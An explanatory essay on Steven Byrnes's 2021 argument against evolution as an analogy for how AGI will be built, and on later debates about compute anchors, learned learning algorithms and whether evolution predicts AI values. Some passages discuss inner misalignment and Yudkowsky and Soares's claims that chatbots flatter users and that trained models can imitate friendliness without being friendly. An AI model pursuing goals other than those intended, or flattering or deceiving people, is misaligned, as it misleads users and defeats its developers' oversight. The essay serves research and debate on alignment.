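# Steven Byrnes's 2021 case against evolution as an analogy for how humans will build AGI

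## What is the evolution analogy, and what did Byrnes propose instead?

The evolution analogy compares two routes to intelligence. Natural selection, a blind search over genes, produced the human brain. Machine learning, which is also an automatic search, may one day produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can work out unfamiliar problems across domains about as well as people can. In March 2021 Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people will not get AGI the way natural selection got the brain, and he proposed a different biological comparison. He posted it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where much of the informal debate on AI risk takes place. The idea later came up in debates over whether evolution shows that AIs will acquire the wrong values,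 or that their abilities will improve suddenly without their alignment (the fit between what they pursue and what their makers intended) keeping up.

### An algorithm that edits another algorithm

Byrnes starts with a program that learns to play Pac-Man using two algorithms. The first plays the game, taking in the pixels on the screen and putting out a sequence of moves. In current systems this player is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. The second algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these weights. It lets the network play, scores the play with a reward function (a rule that might give points for each dot eaten and take some away when a ghost catches the player), and adjusts the weights so that the score tends to rise, repeating this until the network plays well. The adjustment usually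 involves gradient descent, which estimates whether a small increase in each weight would help or hurt and then shifts all the weights slightly in the helpful direction.

Byrnes calls the player the inner algorithm and the process that edits it the outer algorithm. In the evolution of the brain, the inner algorithm is the brain itself, which turns sensory input into motor commands. The outer algorithm is natural selection, which edits the brain through the genome, as genes that build more successful brains become more common. This tends to increase inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, including the copies its relatives carry.

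By this analogy, if a search as crude as natural selection could produce general intelligence, then gradient descent on a big enough network might too, and the trained network would be the AGI. Byrnes thought people in AI safety often invoked this picture, and he named *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, as perhaps its most explicit discussion. That paper concerns trained networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search among options for whatever best serves some goal. That goal may not match the one training rewarded, a failure that safety researchers call inner misalignment. Natural selection, for example, favoured genes that spread, but it produced humans who want food, company and sex, and who invented contraception so they could have sex without reproducing.

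People used the analogy both as a guess about how AGI will come into being and as evidence that a trained system can end up with goals of its own. Byrnes's post is about the first use. He has since written that the view he was attacking was more common around 2019 to 2021, before large language models, and has become rather rare.

### Three ingredients

People tended to leave the analogy implicit, which makes it hard to argue with, so Byrnes pinned it down. What he opposes has three parts, and he names each:

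- "Outer + Inner": people write and run an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner one.
- "Outer As Lead Designer": the outer algorithm does most of the real design work. The engineers could end up with a system that plans by tree search, exploring branching sequences of possible moves, and have no idea that any tree search is going on.
- "Inner As AGI": the inner algorithm alone is the AGI. Someone who puts a question to it does not need the outer algorithm running in order to get an answer.

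His claim is that AGI will not arrive with all three in place. He is quite happy for it to arrive with two.

Byrnes's definition of an outer algorithm includes gradient descent as well as natural selection, so his claim is stronger than saying that engineers do not breed AIs by mutation and selection. That weaker claim is true of most machine learning, but the analogy would still hold if gradient descent alone produced, somewhere in the weights, a complete general intelligence working on principles that nobody had put there. Byrnes granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, partly fit this description. Gradient descent had given it a great deal of knowledge and some ability to figure things out, though he doubted that it could keep extending that knowledge without further training.

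Suppose only the second ingredient is missing. The Pac-Man engineers write the learning program but are unsure how many layers the network should have, or how large a step gradient descent should take. They let a computer try a few hundred combinations and keep the best. This is an automated search wrapped around a learning algorithm, and it may matter a lot to the final score, but the engineers can still explain what the program does and why it learns. Byrnes considered such searches a plausible part of AGI development but did not count them as support for the analogy. The electronic circuits that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s are at the opposite extreme. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* offers them as one source of the intuition that some useful mechanisms are, for practical purposes, inscrutable.

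Dropping the third ingredient gives something closer to a person. Byrnes points out that people facing a hard question don't wait for evolution to produce a descendant who can answer it, but they do keep learning while they think. If an AGI works on a problem for ten minutes, and its thinking in the last five depends on what it learned in the first five, then its learning algorithm is running the whole time and is part of its intelligence. Byrnes calls this online learning, and he thought AGI would probably work this way. A human without it would resemble an amnesiac who can't keep track of a conversation.

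### The genome as source code

Byrnes proposed replacing the evolution analogy with one he called "genome = code". His table for it originally had three rows, and later versions added a fourth.

| In human beings | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code that programmers write for training and running the Pac-Man player |
| Learning within one lifetime | Training the player |
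| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |
| Evolution | Possibly, an automated search over a few legible settings |

The first row pairs the genome with source code, both of which exist before any learning starts. A genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has over 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes concluded that almost everything an adult knows must come from experience, though he added, after a reader's correction, that nobody can confidently convert a count of synapses into an amount of stored information. Similarly, the source code for a trained network specifies how learning will proceed and what will count as reward, but it contains next to nothing about ghosts or mazes. The reward function in the code corresponds to the genome's instructions for innate drives such as pain and hunger.

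The second and third rows follow from the first. A training run corresponds to growing up, and the finished network corresponds to the adult. Evolution did not appear in the 2021 table because the engineers had taken over its role. Byrnes wrote, "This is intelligent design, not evolution!" The later row includes evolution in a limited role. Programmers may well use an automated search to set learning rates, details of the network's layout or the relative strengths of different drives, all of which are adjustable settings in a system that people designed.

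The evolution analogy compares gradient descent to natural selection working across thousands of generations, while Byrnes compares it to what happens in one brain over a lifetime. Almost every later use of his argument depends on this difference, because a lesson about how evolution shaped brains need not apply to how a childhood shapes an adult.

### Two ways to build something brain-like

Byrnes asked how people might build an AGI that resembles the brain. He divided the brain roughly into two parts. One runs a general learning algorithm that takes in sensations and rewards, builds a predictive model of the world, and picks actions it expects to bring high reward. The other calculates the rewards, among many other functions. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, credits Byrnes with recasting the whole brain as these two interacting systems, one for learning and one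 for steering. The essay is by a researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals.

Byrnes thought it unlikely that an automated search would discover both parts at once, tangled together in a structure the programmers don't know. He thought people would likely work out the learning algorithm by ordinary engineering and mostly ignore the rest of the brain, since an AGI has no heart rate to regulate and no need to recoil from large hairy spiders. In place of what they left out, the programmers would write their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy and obvious, and proceed by trial and error until the system does what they want.

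His first argument for the likelier scenario is that engineers who borrowed from nature have copied its products, not evolution's method of search. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds. Builders of flapping-wing machines studied flapping animals and aerodynamics, and tinkered. Early roboticists borrowed from the way people and animals move, and chemists now working on artificial photosynthesis borrow from leaves. None of them ran a long automated search over designs and kept the fittest, except to settle narrow questions such as which molecule to put in a particular spot.

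The argument is weak, and Byrnes came close to saying so. A commenter on the 2021 post pointed out that machine learning differs from aeronautics and robotics in a relevant way, because it already runs on enormous automated searches. Its early successes came from those searches, so its later ones might as well. Byrnes answered that "Outside views only go so far". He conceded that even if an evolution-like search were the best way to make a flapping robot, roboticists would probably never think of it, whereas machine learning researchers probably would. He added that people had kept inventing better outer algorithms and network designs, including the Transformer, while also scaling up old ones. That is a fair point about machine learning, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with birds. His case therefore has to depend on what he says about learning algorithms in particular.

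### What the choice does to a forecast

The two analogies lead to very different estimates of how much computation AGI needs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report on when transformative AI (AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) might arrive. She estimated the computation required from several biological comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a weight. She measured computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer.

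Her evolution anchor adds up the computation in nervous systems from the earliest animals to modern humans and comes to about 10^41 FLOP. She gave it 10% of the weight. The lifetime anchor counts only one person growing up. A median estimate for running a brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, and thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra estimated that this much computing cost about $10 million in 2019. She multiplied the amount of computing by a factor centred on 1,000, to allow for computers being less efficient than brains, and gave the result a weight of 5%. The evolution anchor is still 10^14 times larger, and would cost 10^24 dollars at 2019 prices.

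Neither number follows strictly from either analogy. Someone who expects gradient descent to play the role of natural selection can also expect it to search far more efficiently, and would then treat 10^41 as an upper bound. Byrnes had first objected to a different anchor in the report, which bases the number of a model's trained parameters on the size of the human genome. If the genome corresponds to source code, it is the wrong thing to compare with trained parameters.

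Byrnes took up the lifetime anchor in September 2021, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. His argument depends on four assumptions, which he said he did not exactly believe: human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm; that algorithm is fundamentally unlike deep neural networks; people could understand it, though nobody yet does; and someone will eventually work it out. Cotra had doubted the anchor partly because rich companies could already afford such a training run and had not produced transformative AI. Byrnes replied that companies could not run an algorithm that had yet to be found. She had also doubted it because its figures did not fit what current networks seemed to need, but under his second assumption, the needs of those networks are weak evidence about the brain's algorithm.

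Byrnes also objected to the factor of 1,000, which Cotra based partly on the claim that human artefacts generally use more energy than their natural counterparts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and on his figures a computer simulating one would draw 200 kilowatts. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second therefore already includes a ten-thousandfold energy penalty, and multiplying by another 1,000 counts that penalty twice. A commenter later showed that newer chips need far less power than Byrnes had assumed, and he accepted the correction, but the charge of double counting does not depend on the exact wattage. He guessed that the true factor would be well below 1 after engineers had spent a few years optimising. For example, a ring of thirty neurons that sends a wave of activity around itself takes substantial computation to simulate, but a programmer who understands what it does can replace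 it with one line that computes a sine wave.

Byrnes concluded that training might plausibly cost under $10 million, with industrial-scale systems arriving less than ten years after the algorithm's discovery. By "plausibly" he meant a probability above about 25%. The history of training runs does little to test this. By December 2021 the largest had reached roughly 10^24 FLOP without producing transformative AI, which is equally consistent with Cotra's view that computers need much more compute than a brain does and Byrnes's view that the right algorithm was missing. His version of the anchor needs an estimate of when the algorithm will be discovered before it can produce a date.

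Byrnes's vocabulary also reached the debate over takeoff speeds, or how abruptly AI will go from useful to transformative. A framework from December 2021 sorted the evolutionary arguments in that debate by whether they compare outer algorithms, inner algorithms, or only effects, such as the speed with which humans pulled ahead of other apes. For AI, it treated people searching over designs as the outer algorithm and gradient descent as the inner one, whereas Byrnes had placed gradient descent on the outside. It also used "analogy" for any resemblance to evolution, and many such resemblances do not need his three ingredients. His post therefore does not refute an argument from how suddenly humans overtook chimpanzees, though that argument may still be a bad one.

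### Which route is safer

In 2021 Byrnes had "no idea" which of his two scenarios would make safe AGI easier to develop, and he expected very difficult inner alignment problems in both. He wanted researchers to put more effort into planning for the more likely scenario, and he acknowledged that he might be wrong about which one that was.

Byrnes has since sided with the "genome = code" route, which his later introductory series on brain-like AGI describes as much more promising for safety. Its learned parts would still be opaque, but programmers would at least know which part holds the model of the world and which holds the estimates of value. A search from scratch would produce a larger opaque system in which they might not find either. On the "genome = code" route, programmers would also write the reward function themselves, and Byrnes regards its careful design as one of the strongest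 ways anyone will have to influence such a system's goals. A summary posted with *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists reward function design as a research priority, alongside reverse-engineering human social instincts. He still considers AGI safety unsolved on this route, and thinks a search from scratch would make the problem worse.

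## Will people or an automated search design the learning algorithm?

Byrnes expected an AGI to be a learning algorithm, meaning it should be able to read a book and understand the subject better afterwards. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he observed that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and he presumed that they would invent this one too. But machine learning researchers routinely use automated search for design work, such as producing an image classifier, so why wouldn't they use it to produce a learning algorithm?

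### What automated search is good for

Byrnes answered that automated search works best for algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second, so a search can test it millions of times. It also has to capture more details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks, than any programmer could write down. A learning algorithm is less suited to search, because a single run may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind it are few and general. Examples of these principles are that things seen once are likely to turn up again and that things often consist of other things.

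A commenter objected that Byrnes had ignored much of the research on evolving better learning algorithms, including a 2021 paper by John Co-Reyes and colleagues. Their program searched for new rules for reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards. One search arrived at temporal-difference learning, which people had invented decades earlier. In this method, a program improves its predictions of future reward by comparing each one with a later, better-informed prediction. The commenter thought this result was the sort of invention Byrnes had said never happened.

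Byrnes replied that the search had supplied one piece of the algorithm, the loss function, which is the formula for the error that gradient descent is used to reduce. To run the best of the evolved algorithms, he would still have to write probably thousands of lines of ordinary code for choosing actions, storing past experience and adjusting the network. By his calculation, the search selected from fewer than 2^104 formulas, or about 2 × 10^31. That is far too many to test one by one, but 104 bits, the size of thirteen characters of plain text, are enough to specify the winner. Co-Reyes and colleagues had also made sure that their search language could express existing methods, so the search could find temporal-difference learning. They could also explain why the winning formula made sense, which nobody can easily do for the millions of numbers in a trained image classifier.

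A reader of a draft of the post pointed out that human brains have hundreds of distinct regions, and expected training to determine a similar amount of structure in an AI, whatever large modules people put in by hand. Byrnes guessed that specifying the regions would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand bits, which could come from an automated search, the neuroanatomy literature or sensible guesses. People might never know why one region should learn faster than another, he argued, but they would know how the algorithm worked. He suspected that he and the reader agreed about what might happen and differed only over whether to call it evolution.

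Byrnes's reply to the Co-Reyes example looks weaker now. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in Nature a machine-discovered reinforcement learning rule that outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also beat several leading human-designed algorithms on tests not used to discover it. The rule is a neural network rather than a short formula. It turns an agent's experience into targets for what the agent should do and predict, and some of those predictions have no meaning fixed in advance. Byrnes had reasoned that searching over learning algorithms is slow, and so can't supply much information. But Oh and colleagues applied gradient descent to the rule itself, estimating how a small change to each of its weights would have affected the agents' later performance, which yields far more information than a single score at the end of a training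 run.

People still designed the agents, the search and the general form of the rule, and learning to play Atari games is far from general intelligence. Even so, the result is evidence against Byrnes's view that such searches are useful for little more than choosing settings.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system from 2025, is harder to classify. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. This is mutation and selection, but the mutations come from a model trained on a great deal of computer science, and people can read the resulting code. By Byrnes's standard of whether programmers can explain how their system learns, an AI that writes readable training code is doing engineering. His "genome = code" analogy still holds in that case, with the AI as the programmer, but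 his prediction that humans would invent the algorithm might be wrong. The distinction between engineering and search also matters less if AIs write more code than anyone reads, since the programmers may then understand their system no better than if a blind search had produced it.

Another commenter thought that automated search had already produced a learning algorithm. GPT-3 could take in a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, and nobody had programmed that ability. If this didn't count, the commenter wrote, Byrnes seemed to be defining learning algorithms as the ones humans understand, which would make it unsurprising that humans had designed them all. Byrnes added a caveat to the post, but he didn't think this kind of learning would be enough for an AGI.

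### Five ways to understand the world

To explain why, Byrnes asked how a system could come to build an ever-growing web of concepts, including concepts for problems nobody had thought about. He distinguished five cases.

Case 1 is online learning, in which the learning algorithm keeps running while the system is in use. Suppose an AI has learned that demand for something usually falls when its price rises, and then meets studies finding that a minimum wage does not cause unemployment. It has to work out a subtler view that reconciles the two, and then build on it. A person does this in the same way at school and at work. Under the evolution analogy, gradient descent does this during training, but afterwards the trained network has to do it without gradient descent.

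In case 2, as in evolution, the inner algorithm starts out knowing almost nothing and learns for a lifetime. The outer algorithm then scores the result, makes a change and starts again from nothing. Byrnes guessed that each lifetime would take an early AGI at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. At one month each, 120 lifetimes would fit into ten years if run one after another. If the only information from each one is whether the latest change helped, the search gains at most 120 bits, hardly more than Co-Reyes and colleagues needed to specify one formula. Running a thousand variants side by side and keeping the best would yield about 10 bits a round (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), or 1,200 bits in all, but would take a thousand times as much computation. Byrnes spoke of dozens of bits, which he contrasted with the many gigabytes of information used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing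 system. He also found it hard to believe that programmers would wait years for a slow search to progress rather than look at each result, form a hypothesis about what had gone wrong and try to fix it.

Developers also have a financial reason to avoid Case 2. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the best known way to turn a fixed computing budget into capability is to train one big model, using measured trends in how performance improves with scale, rather than split the budget among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. Developers do use small models to tune the training process before a large run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but that is the limited kind of search Byrnes expected. The method of Oh and colleagues overcomes the shortage of feedback only where a short period of learning shows how good a learning rule is. That condition is more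 plausible for rules tested on Atari games than for a rule whose merits might show only after months of building up an understanding of physics.

In Case 3, the developers carry an AI's knowledge over from one version of the learning algorithm to the next. Byrnes thought they could do this only if they had designed the structure that stores the knowledge. In Case 4, people build the initial knowledge by hand, which also settles much of the design in advance.

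That leaves Case 5, in which the outer algorithm produces a system that already knows a great deal when it is switched on and can keep learning without the outer algorithm's help. Byrnes knew of no example in nature, because he thinks animals are born with instincts but without knowledge in the usual sense. He accepted that such a system was possible, since a snapshot of an adult brain run on a computer would be one. If an outer algorithm did produce such a system, he wrote, the evolution analogy might be fine. He said this was probably the weakest link in his argument.

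Byrnes had two reasons for doubting Case 5. One is that training can reward prior knowledge instead of learning. Suppose an AI has to read a biology textbook and then answer a quiz. It can do well by learning from the book or by already knowing biology, and the more it already knows, the less it gains from learning. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to store that much knowledge, so brains had to learn. A developer who wants a system to start out with terabytes of knowledge can't impose the same limit.

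This worry now looks overstated. Ordinary text is full of things that earlier reading can't supply. A novel introduces its own characters, and a mathematics paper defines its own notation. A network that has to predict the next word must learn these from the page, though prior knowledge can make that easier.

Byrnes's other reason was that Case 5 means "solving the problem twice". Gradient descent builds up understanding by changing a network's weights. The trained network would have to build up understanding differently, in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. Byrnes regarded open-ended learning as the core problem of AGI, and he thought programmers who had solved it once would keep running that solution rather than wait for gradient descent to discover a second. This would turn Case 5 into Case 1.

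### Weights or memory

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who liked the evolution analogy, argued in the comments that GPT-3 already did what Byrnes was asking for, because it processes a few worked examples in a prompt and that processing shapes its answer. Byrnes thought this was more like recognising a banana hat. Someone who has never seen one will understand it immediately by combining what they know about bananas and hats, without any change in their synapses. Learning linear algebra is different because each new concept builds on others that the student also had to learn. Byrnes doubted that activations could support so many layers of new concepts.

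Shah didn't think most people could build such towers either, especially without pen and paper. He also saw no reason why an AI had to store what it learned in its weights. It could write to an external memory and read it back later, or carry a very large internal state forward. Byrnes replied that the problem with notes is organisation more than capacity. Someone who repairs bicycles learns thousands of connected facts about chains, gears and grease, and the right one comes to mind when needed. The more someone crams into working memory or a notebook, the more they get bogged down and miss things.

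Byrnes and Shah narrowed their disagreement to one question. Shah asked whether a reasonably efficient AGI could work without editing its own weights after training, and he thought it could. Constant editing might be the most efficient method, he thought, but he would have been surprised if it were many orders of magnitude more efficient than the alternatives. He expected developers to retrain their systems from time to time, with days or more of use in between. Byrnes agreed that this was the right question but wanted to replace "efficient" with "effective". He thought an AI that couldn't add to its structured knowledge would be limited in what it could do, however much computing power it had.

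Another participant partly agreed with Byrnes. They thought it would be strange for an AI to keep its English in its weights and its French in a separate memory, and asked what would happen when it read a correction to a fact stored in the weights. Shah found the separation plausible and thought that later retraining could merge the two, as sleep may do for people. The other participant expected AGIs to edit their own weights, but guessed that training would also produce the rule for editing them. An AI could then learn online, as Byrnes predicted, but by a method that no person had designed.

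Developers have since largely taken the approach Shah described. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and new knowledge usually reaches them when the developer trains another version. The model writes out its reasoning, and each step becomes part of the text it processes for the next. On long jobs it can keep notes in files or work from a summary of its work so far. Language models working this way carry out long programming jobs and have solved open problems in mathematics. They learn while they think, as Byrnes expected of an AGI, but they keep what they have learned in text.

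Byrnes foresaw part of this when he considered the objection that reasoning is special and needs a separate search. He answered that reinforcement learning could teach a chain of reasoning in the same way that it teaches a sequence of actions. Since 2024, AI companies have trained language models to reason in roughly this way. The training has worked very well, but this favours Case 5 over Case 1, because the training improves what a model can do with its weights fixed.

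In 2021, Byrnes predicted that the GPT series would not lead to AGI, and that if it did, the path would be Case 1 and not Case 5. He held to the first prediction in *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from 2025, where he still expected AGI to come from a more brain-like kind of AI that nobody had yet built. The second can't be settled while people disagree about whether any system is an AGI, but the evidence so far is against it. Models with fixed weights have got much further than the comparison with banana hats would suggest. The second prediction could still come true if these models fail at jobs that last for months because their notes become too numerous and disorganised to use, and if letting the weights change solves this problem. If a model with fixed weights becomes an AGI first, gradient descent will have found a way of learning that nobody designed, and the system will have all three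 ingredients that Byrnes said would not occur together.

### The cost of not knowing what is inside

Byrnes also argued that even if an automated search did find an AGI, the AGI would run slowly. Two networks of the same design, one trained on English text and the other on images, go through almost exactly the same steps, mostly matrix multiplications, with different numbers. The steps in ordinary programs vary much more. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) breaks a signal down into its frequencies, while quicksort puts a list in order. Because people wrote separate source code for each, a compiler can translate each into the instructions that suit it best. A computer could use identical steps for both by simulating a simple universal machine and feeding it each algorithm as data, but both would then run far more slowly, probably by many orders of magnitude.

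Byrnes thought an AGI found by automated search would have a similar problem. If it needed a lookup memory and the programmers didn't know this, the search might build one out of matrix multiplications and leave the chip's own fast memory unused. Sometimes the operations available to the search would happen to suit the algorithm. For example, the update rule of one type of Hopfield network, a model of associative memory, is equivalent to the attention mechanism in a Transformer. But Byrnes believes that an AGI will need several quite different kinds of computation, as he thinks the brain does, and he expected the available operations to suit at least some of them badly, which would slow down the rest. A team that had designed the same algorithm by hand could write suitable code for each part.

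The commenter who questioned Byrnes's comparison with aircraft and robots expected the loss to be small. Developers can choose a network design that suits the fastest hardware they can build, and training can then find ways to use the operations that hardware runs well. For any two algorithms, the overhead is at most twofold, since a chip could hold a circuit for each and leave one idle. For practically any algorithm people care about, the commenter expected the overhead to be well under tenfold.

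Byrnes replied with the example of an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. To carry out a tree search, it would have to follow an imagined game down one branch, keep track of its place, return and update its estimates. He could picture an LSTM doing this only by emulating a general-purpose computer, which is why he put the penalty at orders of magnitude. He then anticipated the objection that nobody would use a plain LSTM, and agreed with it, because people keep inventing better designs. This concession weakens his argument considerably, because if better designs shrink the penalty, then the penalty is mainly a reason not to search with a bad design. His observation that people invented the better designs still stands.

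Neither side had measurements. Part of the problem has since gone away because language models can use other software, a possibility neither side raised. To sort a long list, for example, a model can write a short program and run it at the processor's full speed. This doesn't help with operations that the network has to perform inside every step of its computation, so some penalty may remain there.

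The same commenter thought a fully automated approach would take more like 10^33 operations than 10^28 with foreseeable algorithms, given the weak progress of research on learning to learn and signs that models like GPT-3 were already learning competently on the inside. The commenter called this hundred-thousandfold increase a modest update, in contrast to concluding that the approach would never work. The new estimate is a billion times the largest training run of 2021, but only a hundred-millionth of Cotra's evolution anchor. On those figures, an evolution-like search would need a great deal of computing power but could still work, so Byrnes's case depends on people designing the algorithm first. He thought they would, because more people can experiment with an approach that needs less computing power. A giant government project might be able to run a blind search over machine code, but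 thousands of students and engineers can run small experiments of their own.

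## Does human evolution tell us what an AI will come to value?

Byrnes's 2021 post was about how people will build AGI. In the comments, Rohin Shah distinguished that question from whether evolution tells us anything about the goals an AI will end up with. Someone can accept that engineers will design the learning algorithm and still find the example of human evolution alarming. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes, but humans, the most capable minds it produced, mostly pursue other things. An AI that people train to behave well might also end up with other goals.

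### The argument from fitness

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2022. He argues that training a system on an exact measure of success does not make it represent that measure internally and keep pursuing it in new circumstances. His evidence is that humans don't pursue genetic fitness, which he calls the only case we know about. He also gives an explanation that doesn't depend on biology. Training can correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every training example, and many different goals fit the same examples.

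Yudkowsky uses the human case to dismiss proposals that assume training on a simple concept will produce perfect alignment with it. The human case is good evidence against that assumption, but it doesn't by itself show that an AI's values will be disastrous. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, separated the two steps in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The first is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. The second, which he called more controversial, is that an AI whose objectives included goodness only in the way ours include fitness would not bring about a particularly good future.

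Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's companion website, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains it with squirrels. Squirrels needed food in winter long before they could have understood winter, so selection favoured an instinct to hide nuts. Hiding nuts as part of a plan to have descendants would have required a far more sophisticated brain. Similarly, human genes could link reward to sweetness much more easily than to nutrition, which worked until people learned to make junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to take the same kind of shortcut. They think it already has with chatbots that flatter users, because "help the user" and "get the user's approval" fit the training data equally well.

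### How the point reached shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, developed shard theory in 2022. In their account, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts. These influences form when reward reinforces the thoughts that led to it. For example, someone who enjoys playing with a dog becomes a little more inclined to seek out dogs, and after many such experiences cares about them.

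In July 2022 Turner drew on an essay by Byrnes about symbol grounding, the problem of how an innate circuit can refer to a concept that the brain has yet to learn. Suppose a developer wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will contain some concept of a tree, but nobody knows beforehand where or how the network will encode it, so nobody can write code that detects when the AI is thinking about trees until the network has been trained. Turner argued that the same problem applies to the genome and a concept such as death. If the cortex starts out largely random, as he thought likely, the concept will involve different neurons in different people, so genes can't wire a fear circuit to it, though they can wire a circuit to the retina, whose connections are predictable, and so make the sight of a cute face rewarding.

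Turner considered whether evolution might have got around this because the concept of a person always forms in roughly the same place relative to simpler visual concepts, which would let genes specify the relative position. But people born blind develop a very different layout, and they still care about others. Turner at first put the chance that evolution had found some workaround below 4%. He later raised it to 8%, then cut it to 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after the discovery of gradient routing, a training technique that can steer what a network learns into chosen regions. He therefore no longer treats the argument as close to decisive.

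If the argument is right, human kindness came from fairly simple rewards acting on a general learning process. AI developers also have rewards and a learning process, which is why Turner thought this would be hugely important for alignment.

### Pope's five reasons

Pope applied the point to Yudkowsky's argument in August 2022. He preferred human learning to evolution as a guide to AI, first because AI training resembles it more closely, and he credited Byrnes with making that case in much more detail. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up a learning process and a system of rewards, and these shape a person's values. Pope argued that once we know someone's learning process, rewards and surroundings, we can learn nothing more about their values from their evolutionary history. Gradient descent is more direct than evolution because it changes the network that does the thinking, much as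 learning changes a brain. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than either a brain or a large network.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ, but they think the difference makes kind AIs less likely. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the human genome was too small to hold a complete guide to deception, and that a simple way to make people seem like good friends was to make them good friends. A model trained by gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without being friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. This is a reasonable warning about imitation, but the argument also supports Pope. If the small genome explains why people became kind, it may also explain why they never came to value fitness, which would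 make their indifference to fitness weaker evidence about gradient descent.

Pope's next three reasons concern the amount and quality of the evidence. There are billions of examples of a person growing up but only one of humans evolving. People also differ in their rewards and surroundings, so they cover a wider range of learning processes than one evolutionary history does. Finally, researchers can watch people learn today, but they can only guess at many of the pressures on our ancestors. The first two reasons are weaker than they look, because nearly all of these people share the same basic drives, which makes them far from independent trials, and because humans are not the only species that evolved.

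The fifth reason is the most important. Pope argued that evolution could not have made people value fitness, because selection can only favour traits that vary. No ancestral human had a concept of genetic fitness, so none could value it more than another did. Hubinger and colleagues had made a related point in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper Byrnes took as his clearest example of the evolution analogy. Early humans could not have inferred from what they saw that DNA exists, so a brain that aimed at fitness would have needed an innate model of DNA. A network trained on human writing, by contrast, has examples of kindness and honesty throughout its training data.

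One critic replied that our ancestors did know about grandchildren. Wanting as many as possible would have come much closer to fitness than the mixture of comfort, curiosity and status that people pursue, yet selection didn't produce that desire. One possible answer, based on Turner's argument, is that genes can't locate the concept of a grandchild any more than the concept of death. But then the problem was that evolution couldn't access the concept, even when people had it. Developers have a milder version of this problem. They can reward millions of kind answers, but they can't easily tell whether a concept of kindness produced them.

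Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight as evidence on how training shapes values, and evolution about 4%. The remaining 36% went to other sources, such as economics, microbial ecology, game theory and machine learning results. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply, and later said he had shifted a good deal of weight towards machine learning results.

In 2023 Pope also objected to the usual story that humans are a system that evolution trained on the savannah and that now operates in cities. No one alive today learned anything on that savannah. Each person is a new training run, in which nearly the same learning process starts again with new data. People like ice cream because eating it triggers an innate reward for sugar and fat, not because an old preference has misfired in a new setting. Pope concluded that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He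 didn't think this would be easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know.

Byrnes's objection works best for an AI that stops learning before people use it. But he expected an AGI to keep learning after release, and such a system could discover its own equivalent of ice cream years later.

### What shard theory took from Byrnes

One commenter called shard theory mostly a "sexy name" for Byrnes's picture of drives in the brain, plus some language about shards as agents and some claims about AI. Turner agreed that the theory "inherits an enormous amount" from Byrnes's picture, including from private conversations in the spring of 2022, and he knew of no neuroscience on which they disagreed. But he said shard theory put much more emphasis on how shards interact and how people come to reflect on themselves. He also denied that shards are agents, and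 thought most of them optimise only in the sense that a thermostat does.

Byrnes believed that the shard theory discussions drew heavily on another of his essays, about how much of the brain learns from scratch, though he invited correction. The acknowledged influence is therefore mainly his neuroscience. Pope cites the 2021 post on evolution for the resemblance between AI training and human learning, but there is no good evidence that shard theory as a whole grew out of that post.

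Byrnes also thinks the brain's innate reward circuitry is intricate, whereas Turner and Pope had described it as crude. He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. The circuitry also changes with age, as when sex drive increases at puberty.

### What the critique leaves standing

An evolutionary psychologist objected that shard theory treats people too much like blank slates. Human values are partly heritable, and genes tend to influence behavioural traits more as people get older, whereas a theory in which learning takes over after birth seems to predict the opposite. The psychologist also thought Turner had misunderstood how genes work. Genes that happen to build better brains become more common, so genes can shape the brain without finding anything in an adult one, just as they can build a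 spine without inspecting an adult spine.

Turner replied that selection can certainly favour people who avoid death, but he was asking how genes bring this about. Byrnes found the growing influence of genes unsurprising, because a sheltered child may have innate drives that would make authoritarian ideas appealing but not meet those ideas until adulthood. Pope guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, values included. His 4% was a judgement about evidence and did not measure how much genes contribute to values. When a reader asked about a snake with human-level intelligence raised among people, he agreed that it would probably value very different things because its innate rewards would be different.

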